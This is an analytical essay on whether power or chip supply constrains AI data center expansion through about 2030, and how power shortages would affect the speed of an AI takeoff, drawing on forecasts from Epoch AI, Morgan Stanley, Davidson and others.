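In March 2026, Dylan Patel acknowledged that air permits were a challenge but said developers could go to Texas and "skip a lot of this red tape". But on 21 September, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data center permits (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Patel also recommended New Mexico, where regulators blocked the pipeline for the large project that Oracle was counting on.

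The November elections made things worse for developers. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Ohio held 21 of the 41 measures. Voters in Piqua, a small Ohio city where Meta plans a site of up to 1.4 GW, removed the mayor and two city commissioners for supporting the project. Edgewater, Florida, added a data center ban to its charter. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

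Local votes may matter less than the results for governor. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after promising a moratorium on data center construction until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have also called for a pause (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996, partly because of anger over power bills. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity.

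These campaigns may produce weaker rules than the candidates promised. The Texas legislature could pass the laws Hinojosa wants by the end of its session in mid-2027, so a halt that began in September 2026 might last about nine months. That would fit Epoch AI's forecast of months rather than years. But if lawmakers fail to agree, the moratorium could continue, and a developer who moves to another state has to find land and join a new queue. Epoch AI made its forecast almost a year before the elections and gave little weight in its tally to the possibility that voters would reject the data centers altogether.

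A company can win some local support by paying higher electricity rates, funding local services or paying for new power lines. But it can't count on this to win a vote, because many residents object to the noise, water use, land use or AI itself. The money would also have to reach the people affected, since a tax payment to the state does little for someone whose power bill has gone up.

### Could Earth supply a terawatt?

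Musk's objection to building on Earth also applies well after 2030. In the February interview, he pointed out that the United States uses about half a terawatt of electricity on average, so a terawatt of AI would need twice as much as the whole country. He thinks utilities, turbine makers and solar developers could never build that much generating capacity on the ground, partly because of permits and tariffs on imported panels.

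Solar panels and batteries for a terawatt of data centers would cover slightly under 1% of American land. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that a 1 GW data center would need about 20,000 acres of them, which comes to 20 million acres for a thousand data centers. Panels in fixed positions can stand closer together and might need only 6,000 acres per gigawatt.

People who agree with Musk answer that the average acre is misleading because developers would start with flat, sunny desert where local officials welcome them. After using up those sites, they would have to accept less sun, longer transmission lines and more lawsuits, so each additional gigawatt would cost more and take longer to approve. The 2026 elections make this objection more convincing, because much of the opposition appeared in places that had seen what data centers did to neighboring towns. This suggests that permission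 becomes harder to get as developers build more.

The United States has plenty of sunny land. Epoch AI counts about 1.5 million square kilometers of it, and the 20 million acres needed for a terawatt of solar power are 5% of that. Even if landowners and local governments ruled out most of the sunny land, enough would remain.

Equipment and labor limit the pace more than land does. A terawatt of solar-powered data centers would need 4–7 TW of panels. Chinese factories make about 1 TW a year, compared with 20 GW in the United States, so tariffs matter a great deal. The essay's layout would also take 30,000 workers per gigawatt. If each project lasted a year, finishing 100 GW annually would take three million people, though fixed panels could reduce this to a few hundred thousand.

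The land argument therefore refutes the claim that Earth can't supply a terawatt, but it doesn't show that Americans could build that much capacity quickly. They may have some time, because in the essay's scenario of explosive economic growth, AI worldwide doesn't use twice as much electricity as America now generates until around 2036.

Developers also don't have to build all their data centers in one country. Dylan Patel says data centers are going up faster in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India, although more than 70% of AI data centers are still in the United States. Orbit would be the better choice only if it beat the best remaining site in any country willing to host a data center.

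## Has power or chip supply been the tighter limit, and when could that change?

Electricity limits AI only while data centers with power are harder to get than chips. Since 2023 the main shortage has shifted from chips to power, and in 2026 credible observers disagreed about whether it had shifted back to chips.

### How to tell which one is short

The best evidence would be how many chips are idle for lack of power and how many powered data halls are empty for lack of chips. Companies rarely publish either number, so outsiders have to look at prices and at what owners do with their old chips.

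| What to look at | If powered buildings are short | If chips are short |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Wait in storage | Go straight into use |
| Finished halls with power | Fill up immediately | Have empty racks |
| Rent on a powered hall without chips | Well above cost | Close to cost |
| Price of a used chip without a hall | Low | High |
| Old chips that still work | Owners replace them with new ones | Owners keep them running |

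The rental price of a running chip is easier to find than most other evidence, but it can't show whether power or chip supply is the tighter limit because it covers the chip, the building and the power together.

Replacing working chips is a better sign. Suppose a company has 100 MW of old chips and can buy 100 MW of new ones that do four times as much work. If it has a second powered hall, it can run both sets and get five times its original output, but if it has to remove the old chips to make room, it gets only four times. A company gives up that extra output only if it has nowhere else to put the new chips, or if the old ones no longer earn enough to cover their running costs.

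Companies can also be short of different things. One may have empty data center halls while another has chips in storage, and they may take months to agree on a lease.

### Packaging in 2023, power by 2025

In 2023 the limit was packaging, a late step in making the chips. An AI accelerator needs its processor and memory very close together, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC joins them with a process called CoWoS. In the March 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel said CoWoS was the bottleneck "a couple years ago" and power was the bottleneck in 2025. Dylan Patel agreed and said packaging had expanded quickly because it is much simpler than making the chips themselves. These are the recollections of two well-informed people, neither of whom gave figures for how many chips or buildings were waiting.

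Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a power shortage on the BG2 podcast in late 2025, saying he had chips he couldn't use. "I don't have warm shells to plug into," he said, according to a Benzinga article reposted as *Electricity* (2025). A warm shell is a building with power and cooling ready for servers.

Nadella had little reason to invent this, since buying expensive chips too early is embarrassing. According to Benzinga, he called the shortage of power the industry's biggest constraint. But a company can lack a warm shell because construction or the utility's power connection is late, so we can't tell from his remark how much of Microsoft's problem was electricity.

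### Why chips looked scarcer in early 2026

By March 2026, Dylan Patel thought chips had become the main limit again. His clearest example was Google, which had more data center space than it could fill with its own TPUs. It deployed many Nvidia chips instead, although TPUs suited it better. When Google asked TSMC for more, TSMC said 2026 was sold out apart from perhaps another 5–10%.

Memory was also in short supply. Its makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, and Patel didn't expect new factories to make a real difference until late 2027 or 2028. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported that spring that all three big producers had sold most of their 2026 supply. The magazine expected demand for the fast memory that accelerators use to exceed supply for at least three more years.

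Old chips had also held their value. An H100 rented for $2 an hour in 2024, and in 2026 AI labs were paying up to $2.40. Pessimists had expected the price to fall to about $1 by then, once Nvidia's much better Blackwell chips were plentiful. A lack of powered buildings could also explain why it didn't.

Patel expected the chip shortage to last mainly because a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data center takes less than one. Amazon has finished some data centers in eight months. Until recently, chipmakers could also make more chips for AI by making fewer for phones and PCs. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix, so there is much less capacity left to divert.

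Yet in the same interview, Patel mentioned data center delays at Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Some of these companies had less computing capacity to sell than they had promised. So a shortage of finished data centers was limiting part of the industry even while Google was looking for chips. Memory can sell out despite such delays, because customers order for the hardware they expect to switch on, and they can be wrong.

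### Morgan Stanley's missing third

In autumn 2026, Morgan Stanley analysts wrote that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them" (quoted in Bryant 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, Bloomberg). Behind the remark is a forecast that American developers will be short of about a third of the electricity needed to run the chips the bank expects them to buy through 2028.

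According to Liu, the data centers would need 97 GW and would fall 70 GW short, or 33 GW short after counting on-site power plants. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* puts the remaining gap at 32 GW and says it could reach about 72 GW a year later.

The sources that shrink the gap from 70 to 33 GW would supply 37 GW in total. *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”*, a report by 李 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, lists about 19 GW from gas turbines and engines and 6 GW from Bloom Energy's fuel cells. Nuclear plants and converted cryptocurrency mines presumably account for most of the remaining 12 GW. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, so developers would still be 33 GW short after paying extra to get power sooner.

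Morgan Stanley expects about 64 GW of power to be available over three years, or 21 GW a year. Closing the 33 GW gap would take about 18 months at that pace, or about ten months if the amount added each year were growing by 40%. Epoch AI's forecast of months rather than years fits the faster case and is a little optimistic for the slower one.

A shortfall of a third would also leave AI growing very quickly. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips would need about 30 GW at the end of 2025, and more than 70% of AI data centers are in the United States, which suggests about 21 GW for the United States. Suppose AI accounts for nearly all of the 97 GW Morgan Stanley expects to be added. American capacity would then grow by almost 80% a year through 2028 if every chip had power, and by about 60% a year if only 64 GW were available.

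We shouldn't expect 33 GW of chips to end up in warehouses. Amazon's managers have said they typically buy servers "a few months" before a data center opens, so a company that sees a delay coming can postpone its order. Chips can also go abroad. According to 李, Morgan Stanley has cut its forecast of America's share of the world's computing capacity from 60% to 55%, although slow permits in Europe and political risk in the Middle East limit how many chips can go there.

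Another option, which Bryant reports as a suggestion from the research firm BloombergNEF, is to replace older chips in working data centers with Nvidia's latest. We would expect companies to do this if power were the limit, but Bryant doesn't report that they are doing it on a large scale.

Morgan Stanley expects a power shortage to affect some suppliers before others. Nvidia's chips produce more output per gigawatt than most custom accelerators, so a company short of power would install them first. The bank expects no material effect on Nvidia's or Broadcom's 2027 results, but thinks customers are more likely to postpone or cancel orders for memory, optical parts and power-management chips. If memory makers that were sold out in spring start reporting such delays, that will be good evidence that powered buildings have become the tighter limit.

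### How many chips are already idle?

Zitron (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, believes that most of the GPUs Nvidia has sold are in storage (*Where're All The AI Chips?*). A source familiar with Microsoft's fleet told him it had about 2.2 million chips, which Zitron calculates would use just under 2 GW. Bloomberg separately reported that only about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW of data center capacity was centered on AI chips.

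The two figures agree well, and they suggest that Microsoft runs less AI hardware than its announcements led people to think. But they only measure what Microsoft has installed, and to show that most of its chips are idle, Zitron would also need to know how many it has bought. The other 10 GW doesn't support his claim either, because a large cloud company needs a lot of ordinary computing.

卜 reports in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, a Chinese summary of Bryant's column, that AI companies hold almost $350 billion of assets not yet in service. 卜 doesn't say how much of this is chips, and the total may include unfinished buildings and recently delivered equipment.

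For comparison, Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported that five large companies expected to spend about $750 billion on AI data centers by the end of the year. At that rate, $350 billion is less than six months of spending. Data centers take most of a year to build, so a company could have that much unfinished work without being behind schedule.

Musk guessed that unpowered chips would start piling up in late 2026. Morgan Stanley's forecast makes that guess look more reasonable than it did in March, when Patel described empty space at Google, but nobody has published a count of idle chips that would confirm it.

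### Which delays come from power?

The energy research firm Currence expects 30–50% of the large American data center capacity due in 2026 to be late. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that developers had scheduled about 16 GW for the year, but only about 5 GW was under construction by July. Since such projects typically take 12–18 months, very little of the other 11 GW, or 69% of the total, could open by December. Currence's own figures therefore suggest that even its 50% estimate is optimistic, unless its researchers missed some of the construction.

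A project with no visible construction may be waiting for electricity, or its developer may have failed to get a permit, a loan or a customer. Currence blames delays on a mix of power, construction problems and unrealistic schedules. In 2025, more than a quarter of the expected capacity missed its date, and developers quietly postponed another tenth.

Inexperience probably contributes too. BloombergNEF found that first-time developers are responsible for almost half of the planned American capacity. SB Energy, backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, has contracts for 8.8 GW of projects, much of it for OpenAI, but hasn't opened a data center yet.

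Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50–60% of data center projects to take longer than the one to two years developers are counting on. Her estimate can't be added to Morgan Stanley's third, because some of the late projects might have lacked power anyway.

Morgan Stanley treats construction and power separately. After the November elections, it estimated that about 5 GW of American data center capacity would open in 2029 rather than 2028, as EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* reports. The bank's 32 GW forecast was about whether developers could get electricity for their buildings. Slower construction could even shrink the power gap.

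Power is clearly the limit at two Oracle sites. At the one in Wisconsin, officials restarted the approval process for the power lines to Oracle's 1.3 GW data center. Full power is now unlikely before October 2028 and might not arrive until spring 2029, so Oracle could have installed servers that it can't run.

The other site is Project Jupiter, the New Mexico project that Oracle warned its developer about in September. It will generate its own power with fuel cells, so it doesn't need a place in the grid queue or a gas turbine, but the fuel cells need gas. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) reports that state regulators refused the pipeline twice and that its planned date moved from August 2026 to February 2027.

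Oracle may be able to get around this by paying more for fuel. It already runs a data center near Salt Lake City on trucked gas, which costs about four times as much as pipeline gas, and it is considering doing the same in New Mexico. If fuel makes up half of Rabobank's price for on-site power, quadrupling the cost of fuel would add about $1.1 billion a year per gigawatt, raising the cost of compute by 13%. Many projects could afford that for a year, but supplying the whole 2.45 GW by truck would be much harder than supplying the first building.

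The contract gives Oracle a financial reason to get power to the site. Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) cites a person familiar with the deal, who said that Oracle is responsible for securing the power, must pay the project's debt costs and can't end the lease. Oracle says the site is still on schedule for 2028. If that is right, the pipeline dispute has not yet delayed any computing capacity.

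### Could money run out first?

A developer that can't borrow enough to build is in much the same position as one at the back of the queue for a grid connection. Its project may be profitable at the current interest rate, but lenders who doubt they will be repaid often refuse the loan instead of charging more interest.

More expensive financing could raise the cost of compute about as much as doubling the price of electricity. Suppose investors in Epoch AI's model data center wanted a return of 10% a year on the servers instead of 6.4%. If the servers lasted five years, their yearly cost would rise by 10% and the total cost of compute by about 6%. Doubling the price of electricity would add 7%.

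In the first half of 2026, money was plentiful. Axios reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had raised $255 billion by June, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. By autumn, some companies found it much harder to borrow. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts new AI debt worldwide at $113 billion in June and only $23 billion in September. He says lenders had become especially cautious about Oracle, SoftBank and the "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

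At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, September's borrowing would pay for less than half a gigawatt. But one weak month after an unusually strong one is little evidence of a trend, and the largest companies can also fund construction from their own profits.

If money were the limit for the whole industry, we would expect chips and generators to go unsold and computing rents to fall. In October, Bryant called rents at SpaceX "astronomical" and reported growing order books at makers of on-site generators. Financing therefore looks like a limit on weaker companies, and stronger ones can take some of the chips and sites that the weaker ones give up.

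According to 卜, Nvidia is guaranteeing $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments so that SB Energy can build one large project. Nvidia would have little reason to take on this risk if its only difficulty were making enough chips. It seems to be worried that its customers won't have enough buildings, either because they can't get power or because lenders won't fund them.

Financing could become a much more serious limit later. Building 200 GW of data centers in a year would cost about $10 trillion at today's prices, nearly a tenth of annual world GDP. Investors would provide that much only if AI revenue had grown enormously.

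### The ceiling on chip production

The 200 GW figure comes from Dylan Patel, who calculated how many AI chips the world could make in 2030. He thinks the limit by 2028 or 2029 will be extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. They cost $300–400 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

He starts with wafers, the silicon discs that chipmakers cut into chips. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems needs about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced kind, and each goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other chips in the system, mainly memory, bring the total to about 2 million.

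An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes around 590,000 passes a year. At that rate, making a gigawatt of chips each year takes about three and a half machines. Chipmakers already have 250–300. ASML makes about 70 a year and could reach a little over 100 by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700, enough to make 200 GW of chips a year.

The three and a half lithography machines cost about $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt. They can make a gigawatt of chips every year for many years, so their share of the cost is well below 1%. Patel is still very worried about lithography, because ASML's own suppliers make extremely complicated parts and can't expand quickly. If Patel is right, electricity could also limit AI even though it is only 7% of the cost.

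The price of ASML's lithography machines gives little warning of a shortage either. Patel says ASML has never raised the price by more than the machines have improved, even though customers would pay far more. A regulated electricity tariff can similarly stay the same while the queue for power gets longer.

His 200 GW is a rough upper limit because it assumes that every EUV machine is used for AI, leaving none for phones, PCs or ordinary servers. But the limit could be higher, because he ignores future improvements in the machines' speed, and memory makers hope to stack their chips in a way that needs fewer EUV passes. If later chips draw more power for their size, the same machines would also produce more gigawatts of chips, and the world would need more electricity to run them.

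Patel's figure refers to IT capacity. He adds 20–30% for cooling and losses, so 200 GW of chips would need 240–260 GW of power at their sites, and the next year's chips would need as much again. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that the three large turbine makers might together produce 60 GW a year for all their customers. Chinese solar factories make about 1 TW of panels a year, enough to run 140–250 GW of data centers if AI got every panel. The world could perhaps make enough generating equipment, but installing and connecting it that quickly would be extraordinary.

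AI is more likely to get only some of the EUV machines. If it got half, the chips made in 2030 would need about 125 GW. If 55% of those chips were in the United States, American developers would have to find almost 70 GW in a single year. Epoch AI counted 72–104 GW of new gas and solar power for the whole period up to 2030.

Morgan Stanley expects about 25 GW of on-site generation from gas equipment and fuel cells through 2028, while Patel expects hundreds of gigawatts by the end of the decade. Closing the bank's 33 GW gap would take 58 GW of on-site power, a little over twice its estimate. According to 李, CSIS estimates that the existing American workforce can install 10–20 GW of gas power a year. That makes 30–60 GW over three years, so workers could close the gap only if they installed close to the maximum and nearly all of it went to data centers.

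### How fast AI would have to grow

Power is the tighter limit in a given year if

*C* > *P* + *R*

Here *C* is the power that a year's new chips need, *P* is the new power that developers can connect that year at any price, and *R* is the power they free up by retiring old chips. If chips last five years and sales are steady, retiring old chips frees up all the power that new ones need. If sales grow 40% a year, it frees up only 19% of that power, and if sales double every year, 3%.

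The total also depends heavily on the growth rate. The table starts from Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW at the end of 2025. The last column assumes that average use is 58% of peak capacity, as in the 1 GW data center that Epoch AI modeled.

| Yearly growth | Capacity at the end of 2030 | Added during 2030 | Average use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 160 GW | 46 GW | 93 GW |
| 70% | 430 GW | 175 GW | 250 GW |
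| 100% | 960 GW | 480 GW | 555 GW |

At 40% growth, the United States would add about 25 GW in 2030 if it kept 55% of the total. That is only slightly more than the yearly average Morgan Stanley expects to be available through 2028, so power need not limit growth much.

At 70%, the country would have to add almost 100 GW in one year. Patel's EUV machines could make the chips, but the power would be very hard to find.

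If AI capacity doubled every year, AI would use more electricity on average in 2030 than the whole United States uses now (about 500 GW). Even with unlimited electricity, chipmakers couldn't sustain that growth until 2030. The 240 GW added in 2029 would require slightly more EUV machines than they are likely to have by then, and the 480 GW added in 2030 would be roughly twice the EUV ceiling.

The International Energy Agency's projection is close to the first row. In November 2026, the agency projected that all the world's data centers would use 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, or about 114 GW on average. If AI accounted for two-thirds of that, its capacity would have grown by about 34% a year from Epoch AI's starting point. That is far slower than Morgan Stanley expects American capacity to grow through 2028, even with its power gap. We can't tell from the agency's lower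 figure whether developers would have wanted more, because it is a projection of how much electricity data centers will actually use.

Power seems most likely to be the tighter limit between 2027 and 2029. Chip output is growing quickly, while a large gas plant ordered at the end of 2026 would typically start up between late 2029 and late 2030. If manufacturers deliver the equipment now on order and utilities connect it, chips could be the limit again by about 2030. If AI grows at only 40% a year, the power shortage could end sooner or remain confined to a few regions.

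## What does this mean for the speed of an AI takeoff?

How much a power shortage could slow a takeoff depends on whether the takeoff needs more chips. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software so fast that progress accelerates with little new hardware. The chips are already running, so progress doesn't have to wait for new power plants. If better software isn't enough, progress requires more chips, which need more electricity.

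*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also describes a case in between, where AI designs better chips as well as better software. That takes chip factories but not necessarily much new power, because a company can put the better chips into buildings that already have electricity. Nvidia's Rubin systems, for example, produce much more output per megawatt than its GB200 systems. Davidson and colleagues think explosions that involve hardware might start gradually but could eventually become very fast.

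The price of electricity would hardly affect the software route. Owners of existing data centers would keep running them until power cost about 14 times what Epoch AI's model assumes, and they would pay even more if AI research made compute more valuable. New power would matter only if the research needed more compute than the company already had.

### Can AI research speed up on fixed compute?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers, they might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Tom Davidson examines this objection in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and argues that compute need not be a limit early on.

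The objection relies on the same production formula that economists use for shortages of electricity. Here the output is the speed of software progress, and the inputs are compute and research labor, whether human or AI. If compute stays fixed while labor becomes unlimited, and σ is below 1, progress can never go faster than

*s*^(σ/(σ−1))

times its starting speed. In this case *s* is compute's starting share of research costs, and σ measures how easily labor can replace compute.

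| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Maximum speed if compute is half of research costs | Maximum speed if compute is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Epoch AI's researchers had raised the objection using an estimate of σ from American manufacturing, about 0.7. Davidson, who assumes that compute's share is half, calculates that this value would limit AI research to about six times its present speed. He finds any limit below ten implausible, because it would apply even to trillions of superintelligent researchers, who could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. He therefore thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

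He also argues that economists' estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that a lab whose staff were all as good as its best employee would progress six times as fast as one whose staff were all average. And when AI software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips.

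These are good reasons not to apply a number from a washing-machine factory to AI, but they don't establish the right number. The limit also depends heavily on compute's share of costs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the other two-thirds, the limit at an elasticity of 0.83 would be 8 times the present speed instead of 32.

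Compute's share could determine whether new power arrives in time to matter. Suppose AI increases research labor a thousandfold while compute stays fixed and σ is 0.83. If compute's share is half, research speeds up about tenfold and makes a decade of progress in a year. If the share is two-thirds, research speeds up about fourfold and the same progress takes nearly two and a half years, which is long enough for a developer to install small gas turbines.

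In 2025, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that AI would increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra chips. So even the best-known defender of the software route thought compute limits or other obstacles would probably prevent such rapid growth.

### Two ways to measure research compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behavior of AI labs. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labs responded by using a lot more compute per employee, that would suggest compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other.

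Their first estimate measures research compute as the total calculation a lab can do. On that measure σ is 2.58, so when pay rises 1% relative to the price of compute, labs use about 2.6% more compute per employee. If that is right, AI researchers could largely make up for a fixed supply of compute.

The second estimate counts near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the lab's largest training runs. The largest runs grew so much that each of these experiments became more expensive even as calculations became cheaper. Labs still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding AI researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

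Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and their employee counts included people who don't do research. They also had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't affect the results, but a change in the ratio over time would.

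Davidson had already objected to the idea behind the second estimate. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. He argued that if those experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a strong objection to an elasticity of zero, though it doesn't rule out 0.5 or 0.7, because labs were also hiring quickly.

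If a lab doubles its power supply and then doubles the size of its largest training run, it can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. New power would relieve a shortage of these experiments only if the lab ran more of them instead of building a bigger model.

### What later research adds

Tadepalli (October 2026) found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a software-driven explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. In his model, AI has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks and also do more research with each unit of compute. If AI can do only some of the tasks, the ones left to humans slow the research. If it can do all of them but doesn't become more efficient, the same chips are spread across more tasks.

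It is less certain that efficiency would improve fast enough to sustain the explosion. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of total research effort multiplies the work that AI researchers can do on the same chips by 2^1.07, or about 2.1. The explosion requires that exponent to stay above 1, and its plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52.

This model counts only the compute that the AI researchers run on. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out the possibility that a lack of compute for experiments or training could stop the process. His 49% is therefore not an answer to Whitfill and Wu's question, and a serious shortage of experiments would lower it.

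Cunningham and colleagues instead measure progress with Epoch AI's index of AI capability, which combines many benchmark scores and puts Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Claude Opus 4.7. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each additional point increased research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after a gain of 16 points, which works out to 9% per point. Self-reports like this are probably too high, so the true figure may be even further below the threshold, though it also seems to be rising.

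Both estimates describe the strength of the same feedback loop. Suppose 1% more AI research capacity leads to better software, which adds another *r* percent on the same chips. That second gain produces a third, and so on. If *r* is above 1, each gain is bigger than the one before, and software alone can drive an explosion. If *r* is below 1, the total gain is

1 ÷ (1 − *r*) percent.

At 9% against a threshold of 15%, *r* is about 0.6, so 1% more capacity from new hardware eventually becomes 2.5%. If *r* rose to 0.9, the same 1% would become 10%. Power would therefore matter most when the software loop was strong but not quite self-sustaining. Better software would then multiply the benefit of every new chip, and a developer short of electricity would lose the whole multiplied gain. Once *r* passed 1, progress could keep accelerating without new chips.

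METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, provided evidence in November 2026 that the loop is getting stronger. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, although other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

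METR concluded that a change in the growth of training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public report. Even if METR is right, this doesn't show that Anthropic could have accelerated with no new compute. Anthropic's compute supply was presumably growing throughout, and it needs compute for experiments and AI researchers as well as training.

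Software discoveries may also lose some of their value when compute stops growing. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss algorithms that help only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. AI researchers with small budgets for experiments might never notice that such an algorithm works.

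Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available training compute. But they point out that labs may have found so many large-scale algorithms because their compute was growing. If it stopped growing, labs would have more reason to look for methods that work on the chips they have.

### Would new power arrive in time?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), six researchers at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They count AI as able to do this when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They moved their dates forward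 mainly because of METR's report.

Suppose this AI arrives in July 2027 and its developer immediately orders more power. Given typical wait times for a single project, the electricity would be ready on these dates.

| Source | When the power is ready |
|---|---|
| Rented gas generators | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Small gas turbines | January to July 2029 |
| Off-grid solar panels and batteries | Around July 2029 |
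| Grid connection | January 2030 to July 2032 |
| Large gas plant | July 2030 to July 2031 |

A one-year takeoff would end six months before even the small turbines started up. Only rented generators could be running in time, and there aren't nearly enough of them for the whole industry. The industry would also need data centers to use the new power. Building one of a gigawatt or more takes about two years, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on the AI buildout, although some data centers take less than one.

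A slightly slower takeoff would leave more time for turbines to arrive. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Progress on the measures they could check was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, and small turbines ordered at the start could arrive before the end. By November, when METR's estimate was available, the group again expected the takeoff in 2027. A developer can't safely time a turbine order by forecasts that change this much in nine months.

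Power capacity ordered earlier would still be coming online, though. Morgan Stanley's forecast implies that American AI capacity would grow by about 60% a year with the power likely to be available, and by almost 80% if every chip had power. After one year, the shortage would leave developers with 11% less compute than they would have had with enough power. Even if research slowed in proportion, this would be a small loss in a year when software improvements were supposed to produce a decade of progress.

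A delay to all the planned sites would do more damage. If capacity is growing by 60% a year and every site opens six months late, developers have about a fifth less compute than planned at any given time. In the worst case, with research speed proportional to compute, the research planned for a year would take a little over 14 months. So a six-month delay in the power supply would delay a software-driven takeoff by less than three months, because most of the chips are already running.

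The same six-month delay is a small part of a decade-long takeoff if it happens only once. But if every expansion of the industry took three years and power shortages added six months to each, ten years of progress would take nearly twelve. So even if Epoch AI is right that shortages will add months rather than years to data center construction, repeated delays could lengthen the takeoff by more than a year.

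### Getting more compute from the same power

The quickest way for an AI company to get more research compute is to reassign the compute that serves its customers. AI researchers run on the same kind of chips, so the company doesn't need to build anything. If half of its compute serves customers, moving all of that half to research doubles the research supply. At 60% annual growth, new data centers would take about 18 months to double it.

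There is already evidence that labs can quickly change how they use their chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute running its internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. OpenAI moved this compute from other research rather than from customers, so we don't know whether it would do the same if that meant giving up revenue.

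A company can turn its customers away only once, and it would lose much more in revenue than it pays for electricity. Dylan Patel estimates that each gigawatt Anthropic uses to serve customers brings in about $15 billion a year, roughly 25 times the power bill in Epoch AI's model. A company that expected superintelligence within months might accept that loss, but it would be harder for one that needed the revenue to pay for its next data center.

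The company could also run research jobs on chips that would otherwise be idle while customers are asleep. This could raise average use above the 71% in Epoch AI's model without a bigger grid connection, but the gain would be at most about 40%. Some of the gap between 71% and full use also comes from chips waiting for data rather than for work.

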